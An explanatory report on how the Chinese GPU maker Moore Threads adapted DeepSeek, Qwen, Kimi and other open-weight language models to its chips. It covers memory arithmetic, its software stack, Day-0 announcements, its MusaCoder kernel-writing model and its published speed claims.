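# Moore Threads' adaptation of DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese open-weight models

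## What did Moore Threads announce in February 2025?

Moore Threads is a Chinese designer of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in artificial intelligence. Since February 2025 it has made a series of announcements that its chips run the best-known Chinese language models, including those of the start-up DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Chinese chip makers call this work adaptation, which means getting a model to run correctly on a given chip, though not necessarily quickly. Adaptation matters because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, especially those of the market leader, Nvidia, and developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips need alternatives. Moore Threads made its first such announcement about DeepSeek on 4 February 2025, fifteen days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

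### The company and its cards

Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in 2020 after 15 years at Nvidia, where he was a global vice-president and head of its China business. Xu reports in *Moore Threads soars 468% in debut as China accelerates its GPU push* that many of the company's senior managers and core engineers also came from Nvidia. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 5 December 2025. In its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the company conceded that it still trailed Nvidia in research strength, core technology and customer ecosystem. Global Times reported in *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) that the company's revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

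On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department put Moore Threads and a rival, Biren, on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to ship the company anything that falls under US export rules, including some foreign-made goods, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Entity List Additions* (2023) that advanced computing chips can supply AI for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. The listing restricts Moore Threads' access to American design software and tools, and the company has warned that new suppliers may raise its costs and lengthen its product cycles, as Xu reports. Export controls make the company's chips harder to produce, but they also keep its strongest competitor out of much of its home market.

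Two of Moore Threads' cards matter for the February announcement, the MTT S80 and the MTT S4000. The S80 is a gaming card with 16 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 448 GB/s, according to the company's *MTT S80* page. The S4000 is a data-centre card with 48 GB and 768 GB/s, according to the *MTT S4000* page. Moore Threads launched the S4000 in December 2023 together with its first 1,000-card cluster, as TechPowerUp reported in *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023). The company calls these clusters and their software KUAE. Each server in them is an MCCX D800 X1, which holds eight S4000 cards, according to Moore Threads' *MCCX D800 X1* page.

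### What a language model asks of a chip

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them and run the model. A chip maker can therefore adapt R1 without help or permission from DeepSeek.

Running a trained model, or inference, has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which mostly requires arithmetic. In decode, it writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, which mostly requires fast memory because the chip must read the weights again for every new token. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps intermediate results for all previous tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Red Hat reported that an update to vLLM, a widely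 used inference engine (the software that serves a model to users), saved enough memory to raise the number of tokens that fit in the cache with DeepSeek's models from 54,560 to 512,000.

The memory needed for a model's weights depends on their number format. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 use two bytes per parameter, the 8-bit formats FP8 and INT8 use one, and 4-bit formats use half a byte. Shorter formats save space but lose some accuracy.

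R1 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that divides much of the model into sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. According to NVIDIA, R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The updated version described in Vultr's *DeepSeek R1 0528* has 256 experts and uses eight per token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may be sent to any of the other experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

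Distillation produces a model that is itself small. DeepSeek took existing small models that researchers widely used and trained them further on reasoning text that R1 had generated (DigitalOcean, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B*, 2026). The distilled models imitate how R1 works through a problem but contain none of its parameters.

### Two results and a pledge

Moore Threads first ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model of about seven billion parameters, on its S80 and S4000 cards, according to TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Teases Excellent Performance of DeepSeek-R1 Model on MTT GPUs* (2025). It used Ollama, an open-source program that lets people run language models on their own computers. The company claimed "excellent performance in a variety of Chinese tasks" and took the result as proof that its GPUs were compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The compatibility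 claim has some merit, because Ollama officially supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips but not those of Moore Threads, so the company had to port software written for other chips to its own platform, MUSA. However, TechPowerUp also cited a Chinese report that some users had already set up the model by hand on an S80.

Moore Threads also ran DeepSeek's distilled model on its own inference engine. TechNode's Wu reported the company's claim that the engine gains efficiency from customised operators (small programs, also called kernels, that each carry out one mathematical step of the model) and better memory management. The company presented the engine as groundwork for larger models. It did not compare the engine with Ollama, so the size of the gain is unknown.

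Third, Moore Threads promised in a WeChat post, quoted in The Star's *Tech war*, that it "will open" its KUAE cluster to support the "distributed deployment" of DeepSeek's full V3 and R1. V3 is the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and distributed deployment means spreading one model over many cards. Some press reports described the full models as already supported, although the evidence for 4 February covers only the distilled model. Zuhair wrote in *Chinese GPU Manufacturers Push Out Support For Running DeepSeek's AI Models* that Moore Threads had already brought DeepSeek support to KUAE, and Tom's Hardware, a technology site, opened its report by saying that V3 and R1 were running on the company's GPUs.

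Moore Threads followed up on the pledge about nine weeks later. At a China Mobile conference in Suzhou on 10 and 11 April 2025, it demonstrated live inference with the full 671-billion-parameter model on a KUAE cluster, according to Laoyaoba, which did not report the inference speed.

NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-7b* page describes the distilled model as a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, distilled with reasoning data from R1. The network's structure, which determines what operations a chip must perform, is Alibaba's, and DeepSeek changed the values of the weights. Moore Threads' first DeepSeek adaptation was therefore also a Qwen adaptation, and the company had already named Qwen among the models that the S4000 could serve. The 7B model has none of the parts of R1 that would have been new to Moore Threads' software, such as the mixture of experts.

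### Why the small model came first

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The 7B model has about 7.6 billion parameters.

| Model | Format | Memory for weights | Smallest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16-bit | 15.2 GB | one S80 (16 GB), barely |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4-bit | 3.8 GB | one S80, with ample room |
| Full R1 | 8-bit | 671 GB | 14 S4000 cards (672 GB) |
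| Full R1 | 16-bit | 1,342 GB | 28 S4000 cards (1,344 GB) |

In practice, a 4-bit file of the 7B model is a little under 5 GB, because such formats also store scaling factors and keep some layers at higher precision. That leaves most of an S80's memory free for the KV cache. At 16 bits, the model nearly fills the card's memory, and long conversations or several users at once would soon use up the rest.

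The figures for the full R1 are bare minimums. Fourteen S4000 cards would have one gigabyte left in total after loading the 8-bit weights, before adding any KV cache. The actual files are also larger than the parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* guide lists 715 GB for the updated version of R1, which requires a fifteenth card even before adding the KV cache. KUAE servers hold eight cards each, so the 8-bit model needs two servers and the 16-bit model needs four.

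Choosing between those two rows also involved a trade-off. DeepSeek used FP8 in training V3, as Zhang (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-R1是怎样炼成的*, but Moore Threads does not list FP8 among the S4000's formats. Engineers could convert the weights to INT8, which takes the same space but represents numbers differently and may reduce accuracy, or expand them to 16 bits and double the number of cards. Either way, they would have to split the model across servers, and the cards would have to exchange data for every token. A 7B model on one card avoids these problems, which is reason enough for the distilled model to have come first.

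Memory also limited which models could run on a smaller Moore Threads device, the M1000, a system-on-chip that combines a CPU, a GPU and a neural processor. The company's AIBook laptop pairs the chip with 32 GB of memory, according to Notebookcheck's *Moore Threads intros MacBook Pro-esque laptop with Chinese SoC*. In March 2025 Moore Threads published a guide to running the distilled R1 models on the M1000, *在 M1000 进行 DeepSeek R1 蒸馏系列模型部署*. The guide lists several models that do not work on the chip, mainly for lack of memory: the distilled R1 versions with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters and the Qwen 2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion, all at 16 bits. Even the smallest of these needs 28 GB for its weights, and the laptop's operating system and other software need memory too.

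The guide instead sets up a 7B model at 4 bits. It handles one request at a time, with a limit of 2,048 tokens for the prompt and answer combined. That is tight for a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. If a machine runs out of memory while converting the 7B model, the guide recommends adding at least 16 GB of swap space, which is disk space used as extra memory.

The same guide is good evidence that this DeepSeek adaptation relied heavily on Qwen. Its example of downloading and converting a model uses Qwen 2.5 7B, though the guide says readers may substitute a distilled R1 model. The conversion tool accepts seven model types, including Llama, ChatGLM2 and Qwen2, but none of DeepSeek's own design. One sample reply labelled "DeepSeek-R1-7B" is time-stamped November 2024, two months before R1 came out, so it presumably comes from an ordinary Qwen model in an earlier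 version of the instructions.

### No speeds

Tom's Hardware quickly raised the main objection to the announcement. Its article, *Moore Threads GPUs allegedly show 'excellent' inference performance with DeepSeek models*, pointed out that the company had published neither speeds nor comparisons with other hardware, so its claims were impossible to evaluate. Outsiders could hardly run their own tests, since the S80 was barely available outside China. Tom's Hardware added that a distilled model does not allow a real comparison with AMD, Apple or Nvidia products. This objection is weaker, because those companies' chips run the same distilled models and speeds in tokens per second would have been comparable.

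The S80's memory bandwidth of 448 GB a second limits how fast it can generate text. If the chip reads all the model's weights once per token, it cannot generate more than about 29 tokens a second for a single user with 16-bit weights, or roughly 100 with 4-bit weights. Real software is slower than this, and the company did not say by how much. There was some reason to ask, because TechPowerUp recalled tests from early 2024 in which the S80, a dedicated graphics card, had struggled against the graphics that AMD builds into its processors.

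Without a speed, the claim that a 7B model runs is modest, because an ordinary desktop computer can run the same model. The requirements for running it through Ollama on openEuler, a Chinese version of the Linux operating system, list eight processor cores and 16 GB of ordinary memory, but no GPU. The February results showed that Moore Threads' software could run a current model, which is worth knowing about a young chip company, but they gave buyers no way to judge whether its GPUs were a good choice for running one.

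### The rush of February 2025

Other chip companies announced support for DeepSeek's models at about the same time as Moore Threads. A few days earlier, Huawei said it was working with SiliconFlow, a Beijing AI infrastructure start-up, to offer the models through its Ascend cloud service, and claimed performance level with premium foreign GPUs. On Sunday 2 February, the developer platform Gitee AI announced four R1-based models on servers with GPUs from MetaX, a Shanghai chip designer. Iluvatar Corex, also from Shanghai, made its own announcement with Gitee AI that Tuesday, the same day as Moore Threads. The Star reported all of these together and noted that Chinese cloud providers had worked through the Lunar New Year holiday to put the models online. Zuhair added Baidu, whose Kunlun P800 chip reportedly supported the full V3 and R1. S&P Global China Ratings, in *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇*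 (2025), also counted the US companies Nvidia and AMD among those that quickly announced R1 adaptations.

Other companies also divided the work by model size. On 4 February the server maker Shenzhou Kuntai announced that its small developer kit ran a distilled R1-Qwen model, and contrasted this with V3, which needs many cards in several machines. Moore Threads' results were ordinary by comparison with others in the field. Huawei and Gitee AI were offering DeepSeek models as online services, while Moore Threads had a small model running on single cards and a plan for its cluster.

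The models helped the chip makers' business regardless of how good each adaptation was. Sales of Chinese computing cards had lagged in 2024. The executive Zhou Zhengang told Yicai that in the first quarter of 2025, DeepSeek applications used up the cards that Chinese internet firms and telecom operators had bought (*Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward*, 2025). An industry analyst told Yicai that customers used to question Chinese chip makers about how far they were behind Nvidia and about software compatibility, but that US export curbs had made those questions unimportant.

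## What does it take to make a new model run on these chips?

An open-weight model comes as weights and a description of how they fit together, which a GPU can't execute by themselves. Running the model also takes kernels compiled for the chip and an inference engine that runs them in order across many cards. Much of this software already exists for Nvidia's chips when a model comes out. Moore Threads has to provide its own, and in 2026 it did so mainly for the MTT S5000, its flagship data-centre card. IT之家's *摩尔线程宣布完成Kimi K3适配* (2026), a technology news report, lists the card as having 80 GB of memory, 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth and support for number formats from FP8 to FP64.

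### Converting CUDA code

Developers write CUDA programs in a variant of C++, and Nvidia's compiler turns them into machine code for Nvidia's GPUs. Moore Threads' GPUs use different machine code, so a compiled CUDA program does not run on them. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) claims compatibility only for source code, which a customer can convert and recompile. A tool called MUSIFY does the routine part of the conversion by replacing CUDA's function names and compiler commands with MUSA's. The converted code still needs checking. In *MusaCoder* (2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues at Moore Threads converted example kernels with MUSIFY, then compiled and tested them and kept only those that passed.

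MUSIFY doesn't help when the source code is unavailable. The fastest version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the inference engine SGLang includes compiled kernels from Nvidia, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post by SGLang's developers. That version also relies on network switches that add up numbers in transit between Nvidia's cards. Code like this has to be redesigned for other hardware, even if every function name has an equivalent.

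Moore Threads therefore maintains replacements for most of the software between a model and the chip:

| Task | Moore Threads' software | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Convert CUDA source code | MUSIFY | none needed |
| Run code written for PyTorch, the standard AI framework | Torch-MUSA, torchada | PyTorch's CUDA support |
| Supply ready-made kernels | muDNN, MATE | cuDNN, FlashAttention, DeepGEMM |
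| Write new kernels | MUSA C, Triton-MUSA, TileLang-MUSA | CUDA C++, Triton, TileLang |
| Move data between cards | MCCL, MTSHMEM | NCCL, NVSHMEM |
| Serve the model to users | MUSA versions of vLLM and SGLang | vLLM, SGLang |

Triton and TileLang are languages for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA. A kernel in either language is easier to move to another chip, because the chip maker can supply a compiler for the whole language instead of rewriting each kernel. Torchada works at the level of PyTorch. A developer adds one line to a program, and torchada redirects the program's CUDA calls to MUSA, according to BestHub's *How China’s MUSA GPU Backend Earned Native Support in SGLang’s Mainline*. BestHub also reports that SGLang merged MUSA support into its main code after the release of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. Later adaptations should take less work as a result, since Moore Threads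 no longer has to maintain that code as a separate version.

### Kimi K3, step by step

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 28 July 2026. Moore Threads announced on WeChat the same day that the model ran on the S5000, according to CBINEWS's *摩尔线程MTT S5000完成Kimi K3全栈适配* (2026). Chip makers call this same-day support "Day-0 support".

Adapting a model begins with its structure, which determines how much existing software will work. K3's predecessor, K2.5, closely resembled models that SGLang already served, so most of the existing code worked for it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and differs from K2.5 in several ways. Of its 93 layers, 24 use Gated MLA, a form of attention that stores a compressed entry for every earlier token. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. K3 also adds attention residuals, which let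 each layer draw on a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. The model has 896 experts and sends each token through 16 of them.

The next step is to load the weights. K3's weights come in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and adds a scaling factor for each group of 32. According to hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, only the experts use this format, but they hold 2.72 trillion of the parameters. Moonshot trained the model for MXFP4 and released no higher-precision version.

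The lowest-precision format listed for the S5000 is FP8, so the card presumably cannot calculate with MXFP4 numbers directly. Moore Threads' engineers converted the weights layer by layer during loading, so they didn't need to prepare a converted copy of the whole model. Converting one layer at a time also saves memory. If the conversion passes through a 16-bit format, as is common, the full model would take up 5,600 GB at that stage, while one layer would take up only about 60 GB.

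Neither IT之家 nor CBINEWS names the format this conversion produced. FP8 is the most likely, because it is the smallest format on the S5000's list and can represent every four-bit floating-point value. With suitable scaling factors, the conversion would use more memory but lose hardly any accuracy. INT4 is also possible, since TechNode reported that Moore Threads supported it for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It would keep the weights small, but its evenly spaced values do not match those of MXFP4, so some weights would change. AMD described a similar choice for Kimi K2.5 on its own chips. FP8 weights went straight into the chip's 8-bit arithmetic units but took about 124 GB per GPU, compared with 62 GB for 4-bit weights.

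The format decides how many cards the model needs:

| K3's weights | Memory | S5000 cards, at least | Eight-card servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per parameter | 1,400 GB | 18 | 3 |
| Files as released | 1,560 GB | 20 | 3 |
| 8 bits per parameter | 2,800 GB | 35 | 5 |

Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide gives the size of the released files, which again exceeds the bare minimum. None of the rows includes the KV cache. For comparison, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X cards, which each have far more memory.

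Moore Threads then had to supply kernels for every operation in the model. SGLang's developers found that no existing mixture-of-experts kernel fitted K3, because its experts work on a compressed version of each token and use a new activation function. For KDA, Moore Threads' engineers wrote separate code for prefill and decode, and used a version in Triton-MUSA as a stable baseline for correct results. vLLM similarly falls back on Triton where no specialised kernel is available. Such a baseline gets a model running but may be slow. After getting a first version working on Nvidia's chips, SGLang's developers raised K3's speed for a single user from roughly 45 to 113 tokens a second, mostly by merging small kernels and speeding up communication between cards.

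K3 also complicates the cache. In SGLang's set-up with eight Nvidia cards, the KDA summary takes 54 MB per request on each card, however long the text, while the MLA entries take 27 KB per token. At K3's limit of about a million tokens, the MLA entries take about 28 GB. If all 93 layers used MLA, they would need about 110 GB, more than an S5000 can hold. However, KDA makes the cache harder to reuse, because each new token overwrites the summary. When many requests begin with the same text, an engine can normally reuse the cached entries for it, but it can reuse a KDA summary only if it saved a copy at the right point. Moore Threads added a "Hybrid State Pool" to its version of SGLang to manage these copies.

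The engineers must also decide how to divide the model among at least 18 cards. A simple approach gives every card all the attention weights and distributes only the experts. LMSYS puts K3's attention weights at about 72 GB, which would nearly fill an S5000's memory, so Moore Threads has to split them as well. Distributing the experts creates heavy traffic between cards, because each token must go to the cards that hold its 16 experts and the results must come back. To handle this traffic, Moore Threads adapted DeepEP, DeepSeek's published communication library, and combined it with its own MCCL and MTSHMEM.

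Finally, someone has to check the outputs, since a faulty kernel can produce wrong text without crashing. This happened to Nvidia with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. One kernel in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine could handle only vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the model used 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message instead of extending the kernel, and for over a week the engine generated invalid text under its default settings. SGLang's developers checked for such errors by testing K3 on a set of school mathematics problems after each change to its kernels. Moore Threads included accuracy checks in its adaptation of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程完成美团LongCat-2.0适配* (2026). IT之家's account of the K3 adaptation gives no test scores or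 speeds.

### The announcements of 2026

Moore Threads made at least a dozen such announcements in 2026, and work on one model often helped with the next. The company presented its support for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as a continuation of its work on GLM-5.1, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread is the first to complete the adaptation of the intelligent* (2026). GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same KDA attention as Kimi K3, according to 0dev's *Moore Threads Announces Day-0 Support for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash Model*. The shortest reported adaptation time is three hours, for MiniMax's video and audio model H3, in 0dev's *Moore Threads Achieves Day-0 Adaptation of MiniMax H3 Multimodal Model*.

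The word "adaptation" covers quite different achievements. For China Mobile's Jiutian model, Moore Threads reported stable service under many simultaneous requests, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore Threads S5000 completes the adaptation of China Mobile's Day 35B large* (2026). For Tencent's Hy4, the adaptation concerned training, and engineers tested only a cut-down version of the 770-billion-parameter model. *摩尔线程完成腾讯混元 Hy4 模型训练适配* (李, 2026) reports that they trained this version, which had six layers and 64 experts, on 16 cards for 400 steps. The error on held-out text fell to 4.40, equivalent to choosing among about 81 equally likely tokens at each step. The test showed that the training software worked on 16 cards, but training all of Hy4 would be a far larger job.

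The table also draws on GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread MTT S5000 pioneered the adaptation of GLM-5* (2026), DoNews' *MiniMax M3开源，摩尔线程S5000完成Day-0适配* and 东方财富网's *摩尔线程完成阶跃星辰Step 5 Preview大模型Day-0支持* (2026). Nearly all these reports relay Moore Threads' own statements.

| Date (2026) | Model | Reported details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alibaba Qwen3.5 | training and inference; FP16, BF16, INT4 | TechNode |
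| 11 February | Zhipu GLM-5 | SGLang, FP8 | GMT8 Press |
| after release in late April | DeepSeek-V4 | SGLang | BestHub |
| 28 April | China Mobile Jiutian 35B | inference with many requests | GMT8 Press |
| 12 June | MiniMax M3 | vLLM and SGLang, FP8 | DoNews |
| 17 June | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | long prompts | GMT8 Press |
| 6 July | Meituan LongCat-2.0 | inference, accuracy checks | 第一财经 |
| 28 July | Moonshot Kimi K3 | conversion from MXFP4 on loading | IT之家 |
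| early August | MiniMax H3 | SGLang, three hours' work | 0dev |
| late August | Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA kernels | 0dev |
| 15 October | StepFun Step 5 Preview | Day-0 support | 东方财富网 |
| 30 November | Tencent Hy4 | training test on a fragment | 李 |

### What Day-0 support leaves out

A model can run on the day of its release and still be too slow to use. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro on several chips from its release day and followed it for six weeks. On AMD's MI355X, the model generated one or two tokens a second per user that first day, well below reading speed. The chip could not use the weights in their original format, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the model had to run entirely in FP8. With ATOM, AMD's inference engine, the chip could serve only one user at a time.

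By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised throughput in SGLang more than a hundredfold on the same chip. Almost all of the gain came from replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with dedicated kernels, and the first update brought the largest relative improvement. Nvidia's B200 started from a much better position. By early June, software alone had also raised its output per unit of electricity, at a fixed speed for each user, by a factor of about 1.7. Both chips ran V4 on day 0, so the fact that a model runs on a chip is weak evidence that a customer could use it.

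Shan and colleagues did not measure Moore Threads' cards. They credited only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN software with Day-0 support for V4 and left out AMD, although the model technically ran on its chips. Their standard is stricter than the one companies usually apply in announcements. Moore Threads' description of K3, with its Triton baseline, fits an early stage of this process, and the model's Day-0 speed on Moore Threads' cards could have been anywhere between AMD's and Nvidia's.

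The Day-0 label can also mislead readers about how long the work takes. vLLM's developers published a preview of their K3 work a week before the weights came out, so their Day-0 support took much more than a day.

### MusaCoder

Since new kernels are such a large part of the work, Moore Threads has trained language models to write them. In June 2026 it released MusaCoder-27B, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, under an open licence. The model takes PyTorch code and writes a CUDA or MUSA kernel that should produce the same results. Cheng and colleagues report that they ran all experiments, including those for a smaller 9B version, on 64 servers with eight S5000 cards each.

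They first trained the model on examples of kernels, explanations, corrections and performance analyses. They then had it write several solutions to each task and trained it on a varied selection of the correct ones. Keeping only the best solution for each task had made the model's outputs too uniform for the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from their scores.

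A program called MooreEval assigns the scores. It compiles each kernel, runs it on random inputs, compares the results with PyTorch's and measures how long it takes. A kernel scores −1 if it fails to compile, crashes, gets every test wrong or calls PyTorch's ready-made operations, which counts as cheating. If it passes only a fraction *q* of the tests, it scores −0.5 + 0.5*q*. A fully correct kernel scores 1, plus a capped bonus for speed. In a later phase, the model gets up to three attempts, with error messages in between. To keep the model from learning to rely on corrections, the first attempt counts for 75% of the score and the best for 25%, with a bonus for early success.

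The technique that mattered most in the researchers' tests was MirrorPop, their filter for outdated samples. The model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so solutions from a slightly older version can mislead it. A common filter takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new and old versions, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A token that has become ten times more likely then cancels out one that has become ten times less likely, and the solution looks harmless. MirrorPop averages the absolute values of the logarithms, so both changes count. Without it, the 27B model solved 86.0% of tasks instead of 93.2%.

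The main test was KernelBench, whose tasks range from single operations to whole small networks. The researchers also made a MUSA version. Each model had eight tries per task. "Faster" in the table means the share of tries that were correct and at least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch's standard mode.

| Model | CUDA: tasks solved | CUDA: correct tries | CUDA: faster | MUSA: tasks solved | MUSA: correct tries | MUSA: faster |
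|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusaCoder-27B | 93.2% | 88.6% | 15.0% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.2% | 35.6% | 3.4% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 77.3% | 11.8% | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.6% | 76.3% | 7.4% | 88.0% | 66.4% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.2% | 54.9% | 5.2% | 92.0% | 56.9% | 5.7% |

Training clearly improved the model's reliability. On MUSA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved almost as many tasks within eight tries, but a given try by MusaCoder was much more likely to be correct. The gains in speed were more modest. Only one in eight tries on MUSA was meaningfully faster than standard PyTorch, and on the hardest tasks, the small networks, only 3.3% were. The researchers did not compare speeds on MUSA with PyTorch's faster compiled mode, which they had not yet fully benchmarked on that platform. The paper gives the 9B model's share of faster kernels on CUDA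 as 12.6% in the text, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but as 5.4% in the results table.

Cheng and colleagues also depended on an Nvidia tool, Nsight Compute, to collect some of their training data. It analyses kernels on Nvidia GPUs, so they presumably used Nvidia hardware for that part, though the training itself ran on the S5000. In the *MusaCoder-27B* model card, Moore Threads warns that the generated kernels may fail to compile or give wrong results in unusual cases, and tells users to test each one. MusaCoder could therefore reduce the time engineers spend writing kernels when they adapt a model, but they would still have to check them.

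## How fast do the models run, and how were the figures obtained?

A model's speed on a chip is measured by throughput, the number of tokens the chip processes per second for all users together, and latency, how long each user waits. Two common measures of latency are time to first token (TTFT), which depends mainly on prefill, and time per output token (TPOT), which depends on decode. Serving more users at once usually raises throughput but makes each user wait longer, so a throughput figure means little without the corresponding latency.

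Moore Threads gave no speeds in February 2025 and published its first figures for the full R1 on 20 December 2025, at its first developer conference. It reported that in joint work with SiliconFlow, each S5000 exceeded 4,000 tokens a second in prefill and 1,000 in decode. Notebookcheck identified the model as V3, but this makes little difference because V3 and R1 have the same structure and size.

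### The test behind the figures

The product page, Moore Threads' *MTT S5000*, lists the same two speeds with their conditions, presumably from the same tests:

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput per card | at least 4,000 tokens/s | at least 1,000 tokens/s |
| Prompt length | 4K tokens | 1K tokens |
| Answer length | – | 2K tokens |
| Average latency | TTFT up to 4 s | TPOT up to 100 ms |

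Both tests used FP8 and six servers with eight S5000 cards each. The engineers ran prefill on two servers and decode on the other four, a split labelled "2P4D". Separating the two stages, called disaggregation, stops long prompts from delaying answers already in progress. The engineers also switched on multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them in a single pass. This speeds up decode when the predictions are accurate.

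Each per-card figure presumably counts only the cards working on that stage. If so, the 32 decode cards would together produce 32,000 tokens a second, or about 670 for each of the 48 cards a buyer has to pay for in the cluster.

A TPOT of 100 ms means that each user receives 10 tokens a second, so a card producing 1,000 tokens a second at that pace is serving about 100 users at once. A 2,000-token response takes 200 seconds, which is a long wait with a reasoning model because many of the tokens come before the answer. In *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), engineers at DaoCloud, a cloud software company, set a much stricter limit of 20 ms, or 50 tokens a second, for a service on Nvidia chips. They considered anything slower noticeably worse to read. Moore Threads' figure assumes users will accept the slower pace, and its card would produce fewer tokens a second under DaoCloud's limit.

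### Why decode is the harder stage

R1 uses 37 billion active parameters for each token. In FP8 they take up 37 GB, which the S5000 can read in about 23 ms at 1.6 TB/s. Without multi-token prediction, one card could therefore generate at most about 43 tokens a second for a single user, even if it could hold the whole model.

To reach 1,000, the card has to process many users' tokens together, so that it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With few users, a mixture of experts makes this less effective because different tokens need different experts, but with thousands of users, nearly every expert is used at every step. The decode cards then read almost all 671 GB of weights between them, or about 21 GB each if the weights are spread evenly over 32 cards. That takes 13 ms, well within the limit of 100 ms. The rest of the time goes to calculation, traffic between cards and reading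 each user's KV cache, which generally cannot be shared with other users' requests.

Prefill uses much more of the chip's computing capacity than decode does. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so R1 needs about 74 billion per token, not counting some of the work in attention. At 4,000 tokens a second, prefill performs about 296 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS). 0dev's *Moore Threads Adapts MTT S5000 GPU* gives the card's capacity as 1,000 TFLOPS, presumably in FP8, so prefill uses about 30% of it. Decode, at 1,000 tokens a second, uses only about 7%. The S5000 has plenty of computing capacity for decode but little memory bandwidth, which is why Moore Threads later promoted it mainly as a prefill chip.

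### Which flagship?

Moore Threads also compares the S5000 with "leading international flagship products". It claims more than 74% of their performance in training and 2.5 times their prefill throughput per GPU with 16K-token prompts. These two claims almost certainly refer to different chips. A footnote on the product page gives the specifications of three baselines, and each matches a well-known Nvidia product:

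| Baseline | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Matching Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 TFLOPS | 3.35 TB/s | H100, or its Chinese version, the H800 |
| 2 | 148 TFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s | H20 |
| 3 | 312 TFLOPS | 2.0 TB/s | A100, or its Chinese version, the A800 |

The training claim fits only the H100 or H800. The S5000 probably has about 500 TFLOPS at 16 bits, half its FP8 capacity. Moore Threads reports that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses over 60% of the card's theoretical capacity, which would be about 300 TFLOPS. If that is 74% of a rival's performance, the rival achieves about 405 TFLOPS. This exceeds the theoretical maximum of an A100 or H20 but is 41% of an H100's, a plausible rate for training a large model.

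The prefill claim very probably refers to the H20. An H100 has about twice the S5000's arithmetic capacity, so it should not be 2.5 times slower at a stage that depends on arithmetic. The H20 has less than a third of the S5000's capacity, because Nvidia reduced it to comply with US export rules. The claim could also refer to the A100, since that chip is older and lacks FP8.

If the baseline is the H20, the comparison is relevant to Chinese buyers, but the H20 is not Nvidia's flagship. The comparison also covers the stage at which the H20 is weakest. The H20 should be faster in decode, because it has 2.5 times the S5000's memory bandwidth.

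### The white paper on GLM-5.2

In August 2026 Moore Threads published a white paper proposing to use the S5000 only for prefill. Its main argument concerns AI agents, which reread long histories of code and tool results at every step but write comparatively little. The paper cites research from the University of Michigan and Stanford that found coding agents use about 154 input tokens for each output token. Moore Threads argues that operators who use the same chip for both prefill and decoding pay for idle capacity.

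The paper therefore pairs the S5000 with an unnamed high-bandwidth-memory GPU, labeled "GPU A*". A diagram shows this GPU running CUDA, so it is presumably an Nvidia chip. The S5000s would process the prompts and send the resulting KV cache over the network to GPU A*, which would generate the answers. An example network has twelve S5000 servers and one GPU A* server.

Moore Threads did not test this combination. Its cluster used only S5000s, again with two servers for prefill and four for decode. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about prefill on the S5000 but none about moving a cache from a MUSA card to a CUDA card. For that transfer, both sides must use the same FP8 format, scaling factors, page size and memory layout, or the software has to rearrange or convert the data.

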